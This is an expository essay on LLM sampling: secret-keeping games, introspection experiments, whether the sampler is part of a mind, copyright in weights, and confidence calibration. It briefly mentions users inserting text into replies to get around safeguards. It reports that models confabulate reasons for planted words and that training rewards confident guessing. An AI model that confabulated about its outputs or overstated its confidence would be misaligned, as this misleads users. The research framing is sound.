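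Participants in an online forum debated a version of the game in which the model picks a number from 1 to 100 and writes both the questions and the answers. One argued that, except at temperature zero, the model has not chosen a number when it writes that it is ready. On this view, it has at most something like a plan for how the conversation will go, and even the word "plan" is misleading. Another was willing to talk of plans but did not insist on the word. They agreed on what the system computes and their predictions did not differ, so the disagreement was about how to describe it.

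Temperature zero can make the outcome predictable, but a better test of whether the model has picked a number is whether the number would stay the same if the questions changed. Someone who is thinking of 37 will say 37 at the end whatever the questions were. When the model generates the whole exchange under greedy decoding, the prompt determines all of it, including the number, apart from near-ties flipped by small arithmetic differences. A fixed seed has the same effect at any temperature. But if a person asks the questions, greedy decoding leaves the number open, because a different series of questions may lead to a different number.

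### Thinking of a number

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, built a test along these lines. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. The conversation continued with a set reply in the model's name, saying that it had thought of one. They then asked whether the number was 1. In separate conversations they asked whether it was 2, whether it was 3, and so on, with 200 trials for each number. An honest player who has a number in mind says yes to exactly one of the ten questions, so the probabilities of a yes must satisfy

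P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. They answered that they had a number, then answered "no" to nearly every number it could have been. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models were judging how likely each guess was to be right, which would favor "no" because any one guess is wrong nine times out of ten.

A few totals were close to 1, including 0.98 for Llama 3.1 8B and 1.085 for one version of GPT-4o, but a total of 1 doesn't prove that there was a number. GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in 60.5% of trials, to 6 in 20% and to 8 in 12.5%. Until the question, the conversation was identical in every trial and the sampler had drawn nothing, so any number stored in the network would have been the same each time. Accurate answers would then have been yes to that number in all 200 trials and yes to the others in none. GPT-4o's total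 also changed with the range. It was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20.

In a second test, GPT-4o had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about whether it was heavier than a cat, longer than a door, and so on. On average it contradicted itself after about 75 questions, and it finished without a contradiction in 13.5% of games. When Huang and colleagues told the model at every step which object it was thinking of, and gave it the correct rankings by weight, length and so on, it still finished without a contradiction in only 27.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must therefore have come from mistakes in the comparisons, which casts doubt on their view that the main cause was the lack of a stored object.

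#### Why a chatbot can't host Hangman

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that covers all such games. In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. Suppose the board shows "_ a _ e" and the player guesses K. The host must say yes if the word is "cake" and no if it is "game". A chatbot host that has only the visible conversation receives the same input in both cases, so its probability of saying yes is the same in both, even if it draws its answer at random. To be right every time, it would need that probability to be 1 for "cake" and 0 for "game".

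Baldelli and colleagues conclude that no such chatbot can keep its word secret and also answer consistently. Their argument shows something slightly weaker, because it compares two games with the same visible text but different secrets. It rules out a secret that can vary between such games, but not a network that always settles on "cake" after a given opening and recomputes that word on every turn. That network would be consistent, though anyone who had played the same opening before would know the word. For the secret to vary at random, the sampler has to draw it, and the result has to be recorded where the network can read it later.

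To test real systems, the team played a game partway, then split it into several copies. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the board. A consistent host confirms the word it reveals and rejects the others. Ordinary chat models failed regardless of size, and so did systems with added memory for retrieving facts from earlier in the conversation. The team also recorded failures at Hangman in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, running models from late 2025.

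The same weakness could affect medical training. In the team's other test, the model plays a patient with an undisclosed illness and a student asks about symptoms. If the replies aren't based on a fixed illness, the student may reason well and still get the diagnosis "wrong", with no sign of a problem.

### What private reasoning changes

The obvious remedy is to let the model write the secret down where the player can't see it. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues suggested having the model name the object in a hidden monologue or record it in coded form in the visible conversation. Reasoning models already write text that the user doesn't see. Once the sampler has drawn "cake" in that text, the word is fixed for as long as the text stays in the network's input.

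However, Baldelli and colleagues report that standard chat services discarded this reasoning after each turn because it is long and expensive to keep. The model could pick a word while preparing its first reply and have no access to it when the player guessed a letter. When the team kept all the reasoning, models could in principle play properly. A cheaper design also restored consistency: the model updates a short private note on each turn, and the system puts the note into the next prompt.

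Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini had totals of only 0.64 and 0.205 in the number game, but both did far better at a mathematical magic trick. The model had to think of four numbers, rearrange and discard them in its head over several turns, and finally name the last number left and one it set aside earlier. The trick guarantees that the two are the same. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 145, while success rates without written reasoning ranged from zero to 26%.

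The reasoning models still may not have chosen their four numbers at the start. The trick works for any four numbers, so a model can pick them at the final question and work through all the steps then. Private reasoning lets a model settle on something before it shows the user an answer, but it may do so much later than its replies imply.

### Words that the model disowns

In Huang and colleagues' number game, the words "I've thought of an integer" were prefilled, meaning that someone else had placed them in the model's turn. Lindsey (2025), of Anthropic, used prefilled text in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* to study whether a model can tell that it did not produce a word itself. Lindsey showed Claude models an ordinary sentence, asked what word came to mind, and replaced the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the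 model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

A model could reach this conclusion by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" was an unlikely response, or by checking the word against what the network had computed earlier, when it was about to reply. To distinguish between these, Lindsey changed the earlier computation and left the text unchanged. Lindsey took the network's activity when a user asked about bread, subtracted its average activity for 100 other words, and added the resulting pattern to the network's activity while it processed the sentence, before the inserted word.

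Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as its own and made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one of Lindsey's two examples, the model stated its reason confidently, and in the other it backed away from an explanation that was evidently too strange.

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. To check that the match with the inserted word mattered, and not just the interference, Lindsey also planted the pattern for a different word. Planting the right pattern later, during the question about the inserted word, had no similar effect. The models could still copy out the sentence correctly, so the planted pattern had not overwritten what they read. The effect was largest in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, and smaller in many of the others.

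The visible text was the same with and without the planted pattern, yet the model gave opposite accounts of whether it had meant the word. So whether the model treats the word as intended is settled in the later reply, which depends partly on the network's activity before the word appeared. This supports the idea that later text can determine whether a word counts as intended, but it is also evidence of something like an intention beforehand, in the network's stored predictions of what it would say.

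This evidence is limited. The effect size reported for each model is from the layer and planting strength that worked best, and Lindsey used only one wording of the prompt. Models never encounter planted patterns in normal use, and a pattern meant to represent "bread" may carry other meanings. Lindsey's modest explanation is that the network may have a circuit that checks whether a word fits its earlier predictions. Such a circuit would help detect text that users insert into the model's responses to get around its safeguards.

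The experiment also doesn't show that models have a general ability to observe their own states. In a separate test, Lindsey told the models that a "thought" might be planted and asked whether they noticed one. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it only about 20% of the time under the best conditions, though the released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a planted thought. This test worked best about two-thirds of the way through the network's layers, and the test with inserted words worked best just over halfway. This difference suggests that the two rely on different mechanisms.

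Later work has concentrated on the planted thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) also found moderate detection rates without false alarms, and traced the ability mainly to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the test on large open-weight models. These models could often tell that something was unusual but not say what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Detecting only that something is unusual would not explain the results with inserted words, where the planted pattern made the model less likely to report that something had gone wrong.

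In Lindsey's experiment, an experimenter inserted the words, but the sampler can also draw a word to which the network gave a very low probability. The network processes both in the same way. If the model detects inserted words by comparing them with its earlier predictions, it should sometimes also disown unlikely words that the sampler drew, as accidents. Lindsey's experiment did not include such draws, so it does not show how often this happens.

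## Whether the sampler is part of the cognitive system

If a network classified the unlikely words that the sampler drew as not its own, it would be treating them much as it treats a person's tampering with its replies. This would fit a common view that any thinking happens in the network and the sampler only reads out the result. On the rival view, the whole system, including the sampler, does the thinking. Choosing between these views doesn't require deciding whether a language model really thinks, because a cognitive system here means whatever takes in a question, works on it and arrives at an answer.

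### Shiller's case for leaving the sampler out

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues that the sampler uses whatever mind there is but isn't part of it. Shiller's wider aim is to warn people who study AI welfare against inferring inner states from long stretches of chatbot text, because a simple script has so much influence over the text.

One of Shiller's reasons against counting the sampler as part of the cognitive system is its size and origin. Training a network can cost billions of dollars, while a programmer can write a sampler in a few lines of code, with no artificial neurons. But people also wrote the network's attention formula and its mask in a few lines each, and training only supplies the numbers that go into them. If short, hand-written code could not be part of a cognitive system, much of the network's design would be excluded too.

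A stronger reason to exclude the sampler is that it isn't learned. Everything the system knows about soup and bread is in the weights, and the same sampler would work just as well on the scores of a network trained on birdsong. But people also have mental features they never learned. Psychologists treat the limit on how many items a person can hold in mind at once as a fact about human memory, though nobody learns it, and a top-k cut is a similar limit. Some designs also put a source of random noise among the trained layers, so the unlearned parts are not always outside the network.

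Shiller also stresses how easily a programmer can swap one sampler for another, even partway through a reply, without changing the weights. A sampler could always pick the third most probable word, avoid the letter E, or let a group of people choose. But a part can be replaceable and still belong to a system. A surgeon can replace the lens of an eye, and the new lens is as much a part of the eye as the old one was. The effects of a swap are more informative than its ease. Switching from the dart to the Gumbel method does not change the probability of any reply. Always picking the third most probable word changes nearly the whole reply. Because each word goes back into the network, it also changes almost everything the network computes from then on, and therefore the thinking, if there is any.

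Shiller holds that the choice of sampler reflects the responses people want to see, rather than any the model might want to give. But developers choose the training for the same reason, and their assistants are helpful because people rated helpful answers highly. If a component that serves its makers' interests can't belong to a mind, the trained network can't either. Shiller adds that if changing the sampler radically changes what a model seems to intend, we should question whether it has any intentions. That inference is too hasty, because a few glasses of wine can change what a person seems to intend even though the person has intentions throughout.

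Shiller describes the sampler correctly, and it is clearly a different sort of component from the network. But concluding that it lies outside the cognitive system requires a rule for what makes something part of such a system, and philosophers have proposed several.

### Notebooks and mechanisms

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook to record what he needs to remember. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that other people would recall from memory. Clark and Chalmers argued that if something outside the head does a job that people would call cognitive if it happened inside the head, then it is cognitive too. This is known as the parity principle.

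Psychologists have long treated randomness as part of the person choosing, as in Thurstone's fluctuating cravings and Luce's weighted lottery. The parity principle counts an external process as cognitive if it would count as cognitive inside the head, so a lottery that runs in a separate program should count too. But applying the principle requires an agreed boundary between inside and outside. Otto's skull provides one, while a server has no equivalent, and people dispute which of its programs count as inside.

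Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without checking. They added, with some doubt, that he had endorsed its contents earlier. The sampler is more constantly available than the notebook, which Otto can leave behind. It also meets the trust condition in a thin sense, because the next forward pass takes in the drawn word without any check on whether it was a good choice. Nothing obviously corresponds to the earlier endorsement, except perhaps the probability the network gave the word.

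Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that the extended mind thesis confuses being connected to a thinker with being part of one. Someone who does a sum on paper depends on the pencil, but the pencil doesn't think. Adams and Aizawa reserve the word "cognitive" for processes that involve representations whose meaning doesn't depend on people's conventions. The sampler's random number normally has no meaning, so the sampler doesn't qualify as cognitive. The network may not qualify either, because it got its words and their meanings from human text.

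Another critic, Robert Rupert, identifies the cognitive system with the lasting set of mechanisms that work together across a wide range of tasks. His definition excludes notebooks and pencils, which people pick up and put down, but it seems to include the sampler, which takes part in every reply the system writes. So a person can reject the extended mind and still consider the sampler part of the cognitive system.

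Philosophers of science have a similar problem when they ask which parts of a brain belong to the mechanism for some activity. Carl Craver's test, mutual manipulability, requires that researchers be able to change the activity by changing the part, and to change the part by changing the activity. For example, damage to the hippocampus impairs a rat's ability to find its way through a maze, and putting the rat in a maze changes what its hippocampus does.

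If the activity is writing a reply, the sampler passes both halves of the test. Changing the random number from 0.70 to 0.60 changes the word from "bread" to "soup". Changing the task from naming a capital to starting a story also changes the sampler's work, because its line is then divided into hundreds of short stretches instead of one long one. The random number generator by itself passes only the first half. A longer reply uses more of its numbers, but changing the task doesn't affect which numbers come next. On this test, the generator looks like an input, while the rule that turns scores and a number into a word looks like a component.

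The answer changes if the activity is calculating the probabilities of the next word. Changing the sampler at that step doesn't affect those probabilities, so the sampler doesn't count as a component. The test also requires some prior idea of what the whole system is. A user's question changes the reply, and the reply changes what the user types next, so the user also passes both halves of the test. Craver rules out such cases by requiring a component to already be part of the system, but for a language model, people hoped the test would decide which things are part of the system.

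### Where control ends

Reinforcement learning engineers have to separate the agent, which learns and makes decisions, from the environment it interacts with. The standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, treats anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A robot's motors therefore usually count as part of the environment, even though they are inside the robot.

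By this rule, the sampler is also part of the environment. The network can't set the random number, and it can set the temperature only if a developer gives it a tool to do so. At most, it can make one word so probable that almost any random number will select it.

But the same textbook defines an agent's policy as the probability of each action in each situation, and has the agent select the action. That puts the draw on the agent's side. Mathematically, there is nothing to choose between the two descriptions. Suppose a grader gives one point for "soup" and nothing for "bread" or "fish". If the actions are words, the agent picks "soup" 67% of the time and averages 0.67 points. If the action is the whole list of probabilities, the agent does the same thing every time, the environment draws the word, and the average is again 0.67. Both come to

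Σ p_a × r_a

where p_a is the probability of word a and r_a is its reward. Since the sum is the same, the best way to improve the network is the same as well. Engineers can put the boundary wherever it makes the problem easier to handle, so their practice gives little support to either side in the dispute about minds.

### What the draw does for the network

The argument for including the sampler is that the network can't generate text alone. The network only produces scores for the next token, and something must use those scores to choose a token before generation can continue. Solving a mathematics problem may take hundreds of steps, each of which builds on the text so far, so on this view the ability to solve it belongs to the network and sampler together.

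A power cable is also necessary, yet nobody calls it part of a mind. But the cable has no influence over which line of reasoning the system follows, while the sampler may determine it by picking a single word. The loop doesn't need that pick to be random. Greedy decoding would keep the loop running, and "soft" reasoning does so with blended vectors and no selection at all. This argument therefore supports counting word selection as part of the system, but not randomness itself.

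Training gives chance itself a larger role, because reinforcement learning adjusts the network according to the answers that the sampler happened to draw and the scores that a grader gave them. A simple version of the rule, as it applies to the scores at one step, is

change in z_i = η × r × (d_i − p_i)

Here r is the reward, η is a small step size, and d_i is 1 for the token that the sampler drew and 0 for the others. A real program changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting the weights. Suppose η is 0.1 and the grader gives a reward of 1 for either "soup" or "bread". If the sampler draws "bread", the score for "bread" rises by 0.076 and the score for "soup" falls by 0.067. If it draws "soup", the score for "soup" rises by 0.033 and the score for "bread" falls by 0.024. Although both words earn the same reward, a different random number during training produces a different network.

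These accidents partly cancel out over many draws, and training programs reduce them further by subtracting a typical reward from r, so that only better-than-usual answers gain probability. The trained network is still fitted to a particular way of sampling. Its answers were rewarded when sampled at the training temperature, so its probabilities may work less well at another temperature, as DeepSeek's advice to stay between 0.5 and 0.7 suggests. Shiller's claim that people can change the sampler at will is therefore truer of a base model, which learns to predict existing text without any sampling, than of the assistants that most people use.

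The weak point in this argument is that the grader and the people who write the training problems also shape the network. Teachers have a lasting effect on a person's mind without being part of it. The sampler has a better claim than the grader to being part of the cognitive system, mainly because the grader is used only during training, while the sampler keeps drawing from the probabilities it helped to form.

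### Alice disappears

Some patterns in a system's behaviour arise only from the network and the sampler together. In a programmer's example, five speakers, Alice, Bob, Blake, Charles and Cathryn, are equally likely to speak next. Suppose the first letter of each name is a separate token. The network then correctly gives A a probability of 20%, and B and C 40% each, because two names start with B and two with C. If the sampler keeps only the top two tokens, it drops A, so Alice is never chosen.

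| Sampler | Alice | Bob | Blake | Charles | Cathryn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no cut | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Temperature 1, top two tokens | 0% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Temperature 0.5, no cut | 11% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

(The last row adds up to 99% because of rounding.)

The network gives all five people the same probability, and the sampler's rule contains no names or letters, but together they form a system that avoids Alice. This also depends on how the text is split into tokens. If each name were a single token, the five names would remain equally likely at a low temperature.

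The programmer tested the idea by training small models on web text, one of them with a tokenizer that always split off an initial "c". The split made little difference when the sampler drew from the raw probabilities. When the sampler used a temperature of 0.8 and kept only the top 200 tokens, the split raised the share of words starting with "c" from about 4% to 10%. A similar model trained on Shakespeare often wrote about clowns and Capulets. Ordinary tokenizers keep most common words whole, so this bias must be much smaller in commercial models, though it could still favour a prefix such as "un-" or a word that opens many different phrases.

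The system's avoidance of Alice depends on both the network's probabilities and the top-two rule, since the rule would have dropped B if the network had ranked B last. A typist with a broken A key will never write "Alice" either, but that key fails whatever the typist has in mind, and nobody would say that the keyboard belongs to the typist's mind. Anyone who wants to predict or explain the system's bias has to study the network and the rule together. This is a good reason to treat the whole system as the thing that behaves, though a pattern of behaviour may fall well short of a preference in the psychological sense.

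As the table shows, the bias disappears with no cut and a temperature of 1, and the sampler adds only chance. The settings that Anthropic requires for its newest models come close to this, so the sampler contributes very little to the system's character. A severe cut or a low temperature makes the sampler's contribution large.

### Candidates for the whole

So far the choice has been between the network and the whole system, but there are other candidates. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers, who co-wrote "The Extended Mind", asks what a person is talking to in a conversation with a chatbot. The weights don't work as an answer, because they are only numbers and do nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine doesn't work either, because it serves many users at once, and successive turns of one conversation may go to different machines.

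Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, considers a cluster of chips that interweaves the computations for many chats. If the computations for a single chat could support consciousness, the cluster might hold many minds or at most one. Shiller finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

Chalmers settles on a virtual entity tied to a thread. A thread is a series of computations, possibly on different machines, in which each computation receives the conversation so far from the previous one. An online shopping cart is also a virtual entity. It stays the same cart from page to page, whichever of the shop's computers is handling it.

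The text connects each stage of Chalmers's thread to the next, and the sampler picked every word of the model's own turns. A server may also keep the network's intermediate results, but it can recompute them from the text. When a user regenerates a reply, the same history gets two continuations, and the sampler's random draw may be the only reason they differ. The thread then forks, and there seems to be no reason to call one branch the original and the other a copy.

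The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anyone persists through such a conversation. Part of Birch's argument is that when the sampler chooses at random, the network's state at one step leaves many next states possible, which is too little continuity for a single person. This can't be the whole difficulty, since it disappears at temperature zero, as Birch acknowledges in a footnote. And someone who rolls a die to choose a Sunday activity remains the same person after following the result. Continuity depends on whether the later state builds on the earlier one, and the network's later states build on everything in the text.

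Some services already send different messages in one conversation to different networks, and a programmer could in principle alternate between two companies' models at every token. A critic of the thread view expects that the resulting text would still read like one speaker, and concludes that a thread is just a series of separate events, each of which produces one token from the text so far and whatever weights are in use.

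The sampled-character view gives the subject the shortest existence of any view. It holds that the subject is a character that comes into being when it is sampled and is gone when the processing ends. Before the reply, the network supports a range of characters who could speak, much as it supports a range of objects in twenty questions, and the draw produces one of them. Birch compares chatbots with a clinic where patients see a new doctor at every appointment, and each doctor has only the notes from previous appointments. On the sampled-character view, each doctor would exist only long enough to say one thing.

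| Candidate | How many there are | Place of the draw | While the system reads a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One per set of weights, or one per running copy | Outside it | Fully at work |
| Whole system | One per running copy | One of its operations | At work, with the sampler idle |
| Thread | One per conversation, more if it forks | Supplies the words that link its stages | At work |
| Sampled character | At least one per turn | Brings it into being | Does not exist |

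#### Reading without drawing

The last column is a problem for the view that the draw is essential. When a system generates a thousand-word reply, it makes a draw for every token. If someone then pastes the same conversation into a new window, the network processes the reply as part of the prompt and computes the same intermediate results, apart from rounding, without any draws. If a character needs a draw to exist, it existed in the first window but not in the second, although the network did the same arithmetic in both.

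Ordinary conversations raise the same problem. Unless the server has kept its intermediate results, the network processes the whole history again with each new message. After twenty further messages, it has gone through its first reply twenty-one times, but the sampler drew that reply's tokens only the first time. Someone who locates a mind in the network's computation has to count all twenty-one passes, while someone who locates it in the sampled character counts only the first.

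To keep a character's existence from depending on the sampler's draw, we could say that a character exists to the extent that the network carries out computations on its behalf. But this may imply that many characters exist at once, because a single forward pass prepares for many possible continuations, and each might involve a different character.

A better reply for a defender of the whole system is that reading and writing involve the same steps of computation, but the steps have different effects. A change in the scores can change the next word when the system writes, but not when it reads, because the next word is already there. Servers can so skip computing the scores for every position but the last when the system reads. Similarly, someone reading a letter aloud may say the same words in the same order as its writer, but only the writer could have chosen different ones. The objection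 therefore counts against the idea that thinking needs a draw, but not against the weaker claim that saying something needs one.

The contrast between reading and writing is also not sharp. To save time, some servers have a small, fast model draw several tokens in advance. The large network then processes them all at once, as it would a prompt, and the server accepts or rejects each one by a random rule that preserves the large network's output probabilities. The small model therefore draws each accepted token before the large network runs the forward pass used to check it.

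### Where the copy of a novel is

Courts face a version of the same boundary problem. More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse AI companies of infringing copyright. If a network's weights contain a copy of a novel, making the model infringes the copyright even if nobody asks for the novel, unless a defence such as fair use applies. If the copy is created only when the system generates the words, the output may infringe but the model doesn't.

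In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) separate the network's fixed probabilities from the procedure that uses them to pick tokens. (Lemley has represented the defendants in some of these lawsuits.) They call a text memorised when training has made the network give it unusually high probability. Given a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and decoded without randomness, Llama 3.1 70B produced nearly the entire book, with a 99.2% match to the original. The same procedure failed for Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although Meta had trained the model on that book too.

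Between these extremes are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of random attempts. Lemley and Cooper are inclined to say that the model holds only the ingredients of these works, not copies. They reason that if the text from the one successful attempt in a thousand was already in the model, then so were the texts from the other 999, along with more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Microsoft Word can also be used to produce any novel, but nobody thinks it contains those novels.

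They see the difficulty with this themselves. One in a thousand is far above chance. For comparable books that the model had never seen, the probability of producing a given passage was at most about one in ten million billion. The number of attempts a text needs also depends on the decoder. If each token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.87 given the ones before it, a sampler at temperature 1 produces the passage word for word about once in a thousand attempts, because 0.87 to the power of 50 is about 0.001. Greedy decoding produces it every time, because a token with a probability of 0.87 is always the most likely one. So if a copy is whatever a user can get out easily, whether the same weights contain the passage depends on the user's decoder.

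In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) also consider the user's role. Researchers who extract a book usually supply some of its text and know what they are looking for, so a successful extraction doesn't by itself show that the model holds a copy. They argue that an encrypted file to which nobody has the key is not a copy, even though it contains all the information. Lemley and Cooper answer that the prompt affects whether a memorised text becomes visible, not whether training encoded it, since a few words from the opening can't be the source of the other three hundred pages.

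A German court has treated a model's network as containing copies of songs. GEMA, a society that manages songwriters' rights, sued the music generator Suno over six songs, including "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool". Munich Regional Court I (2026) describes the transformer part of Suno's system as deterministic up to and including the softmax, and says randomness is possible only when the system selects a token. Suno had argued that its random selection was meant to produce variety, not replicas, and that GEMA's side had needed 338 attempts with the full lyrics in the prompt. The court nevertheless ordered Suno to stop reproducing the songs in Germany by storing them as model parameters.

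*German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also keep an imperfect version of the original. An English court had reached the opposite conclusion about an image generator in 2025. The law firm Pinsent Masons summarises the opposing view among copyright experts, which is that a model stores scattered information and assembles a work only in response to a prompt, on the basis of probability.

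Comparing the network to an MP3 file makes the decoder a kind of music player. American law defines a copy as something from which people can perceive a work "with the aid of a machine or device", and a player is not part of the recording. The comparison fits the view that the network is where the system stores what it knows. It is less helpful for deciding what does the thinking, because a sampler, unlike a music player, can change the content of the output.

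A developer can also suppress a text without changing the weights that encode it. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) pairs a risky model, which may have learned protected works, with a safe one that has not, and at every step limits how far the combined probabilities may depart from the safe model's. If the weights contain a copy, this method leaves it there. Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court might accept that the copy remains but consider it too trivial to infringe if users can't practically extract it, though no court has yet ruled on such a case.

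## Whether probabilities or sampled words express beliefs

A network's weights might hold beliefs that the system never asserts, if they can hold a novel without the system ever printing it. Researchers often write that a model is "80% sure" of something, but they measure this in several ways, which can give widely different results for the same model and question.

### Four numbers for one question

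*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) discusses the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", to which the correct answer is yes. Suppose a network assigns these probabilities to the first token of its reply: "Yes" 0.60, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.12, "Probably" 0.10 and "He" 0.08. After "He", it assigns 0.75 to "did" and 0.25 to "didn't".

The token "Yes" has a probability of 0.60. The probability of a yes in any wording is higher, because it includes "Absolutely" and "He did":

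0.60 + 0.10 + 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.76

A user could also ask the model how confident it is, but the sampler draws that answer too. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to state their confidence, treats the numbers from 0 to 100 as possible tokens and computes a probability for each. Suppose the network gives "95" a probability of 0.7, "90" 0.2 and "60" 0.1. The stated confidence will then usually be 95%, but one time in ten it will be 60%.

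Finally, a researcher could train a probe, a small separate program that reads the network's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is true. Suppose the probe's estimate is 0.70.

| Quantity | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability of a yes in any wording | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Stated confidence | 95%, in 70% of replies | 95%, in 91% of replies |
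| Probe, while the network reads the question | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Changing the temperature doesn't change the probe's estimate, because the sampler applies the temperature after the forward pass. So whether a programmer can change a model's beliefs by changing the temperature depends on which of these quantities, if any, is the belief.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a model's confidence as its credence, or degree of belief, that an answer is correct, however it is worded. It treats stated confidence and similar figures as estimates of that credence, and tests whether they fit any coherent set of credences.

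### Are token probabilities credences?

The way developers train a base model gives some reason to think so. For each word of the training text, the network receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Aboulalaâ notes that this is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster minimises the expected penalty only by reporting the true probabilities. Suppose 80% of the texts that contain "taxation is" continue with "theft" and 20% with "just". A network that gives these words 0.8 and 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.50. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the average rises to 0.93, so training discourages overconfidence.

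Derek Shiller, who opposes counting the sampler as part of the mind (see the last section), uses "taxation is" to argue the opposite. A network trained mostly on libertarian texts, with a few socialist ones, has to give weight to both continuations because both occur, but it does not have to take a side. The 0.8 is a forecast about who is writing, and it would be equally accurate whether or not taxation is theft. Aboulalaâ similarly writes that high probability means "typical, not correct", and that the training objective does not refer to the truth.

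Shiller also compares the network to someone predicting what share of students will choose each answer in a multiple-choice exam. If half of the students will choose a tempting wrong answer, the predictor should give that answer 50%, even if they are certain it is incorrect. Predicting the students' answers takes more than knowing the correct one, and the prediction does not reveal which answer the predictor accepts.

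In another of Shiller's examples, a network gives 99% of its probability to the nonsense words "foo" and "bar" and divides the remaining 1% among real words. A sampler that discards the nonsense words could still produce almost ordinary text. This shows that the absolute size of a token's probability means little, but the ratios between probabilities may still matter, since "theft" could still be four times as likely as "just".

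These objections are strongest for a base model continuing a text by an unknown author. When a user asks an assistant a factual question, the context settles who is supposed to be speaking, and developers have usually trained the assistant on ratings or checks that favour correct answers. Its probabilities might then track the truth, which researchers can test.

### Calibration before and after post-training

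A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research since 2022. This research generally found that base models were well calibrated, and found that post-training, the further training that turns them into assistants, made their calibration much worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that calibration worsened even when accuracy improved.

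Most early tests used multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested open-ended questions, grouping sampled answers by meaning, and found base models "remarkably calibrated" on these too. The proposed explanation builds on a mathematical link between calibration and low training loss. Roughly, if a network were systematically overconfident, a simple adjustment would reduce its loss, so training tends to remove the overconfidence.

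This partly answers Shiller, because a network trained only to predict text can end up with probabilities that match how often answers are true. But calibration doesn't require belief. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a sign that always shows "30% chance of rain" is perfectly calibrated. Keeling and Street quote earlier researchers who pointed out that a model could also be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. An accurate model can also be badly calibrated, for example if its most probable answer is always right but never has a probability above 0.6.

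Post-training can change the probabilities considerably. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) applied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers to Qwen3-8B and tested it on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its reasoning became more accurate, but a measure of its calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

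*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted confident errors at successive stages in the training of Tülu 3, an open model. The base model made about 60, and the count rose to 258 after training on example replies, 621 after training on preferences between replies, and 852 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The last figure is 13.7 times the first but only 3.83% of the cases tested.

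Training on examples doesn't always damage calibration. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that it produced much better calibration than reinforcement learning, even on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The results may differ from Tülu 3's because the models in this study were trained to make classification decisions, while Tülu 3 was trained as a general assistant.

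The study also sampled 64 answers per question from the base models to see whether reinforcement learning could have selected well-calibrated ones. It found no well-calibrated answers, because the final token of the answer repeatedly had a very high probability already. By that point the written reasoning has usually fixed the answer, as with the robot that had to go left or right. A researcher would have to run the reasoning many times to find out how strongly the model favours an answer overall.

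Part of the overconfidence comes from the rewards. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* also cites evidence that the reward models used in some post-training, which rate replies in place of human judges, give higher scores to confident replies whether or not they are correct.

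Assistants are also significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, according to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. This is a problem for the view that token probabilities are credences, since a person's confidence that Canberra is the capital of Australia shouldn't depend on who mentioned it first. But people also defend their own statements more stubbornly than other people's, so the finding may show a biased belief rather than no belief.

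A common repair is temperature scaling, which *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) describes before proposing a more elaborate method. Developers choose the temperature at which a model's probabilities best match its accuracy on test questions. If a model gives its preferred answer 0.95 and the only alternative 0.05 but is right just 81% of the time, dividing its scores by a temperature of 2 lowers the 0.95 to 0.81 and keeps the answers in the same order. It seems more natural to think that the developer has corrected the scale on which people read the scores than that the developer has made the model humbler.

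### From words to propositions

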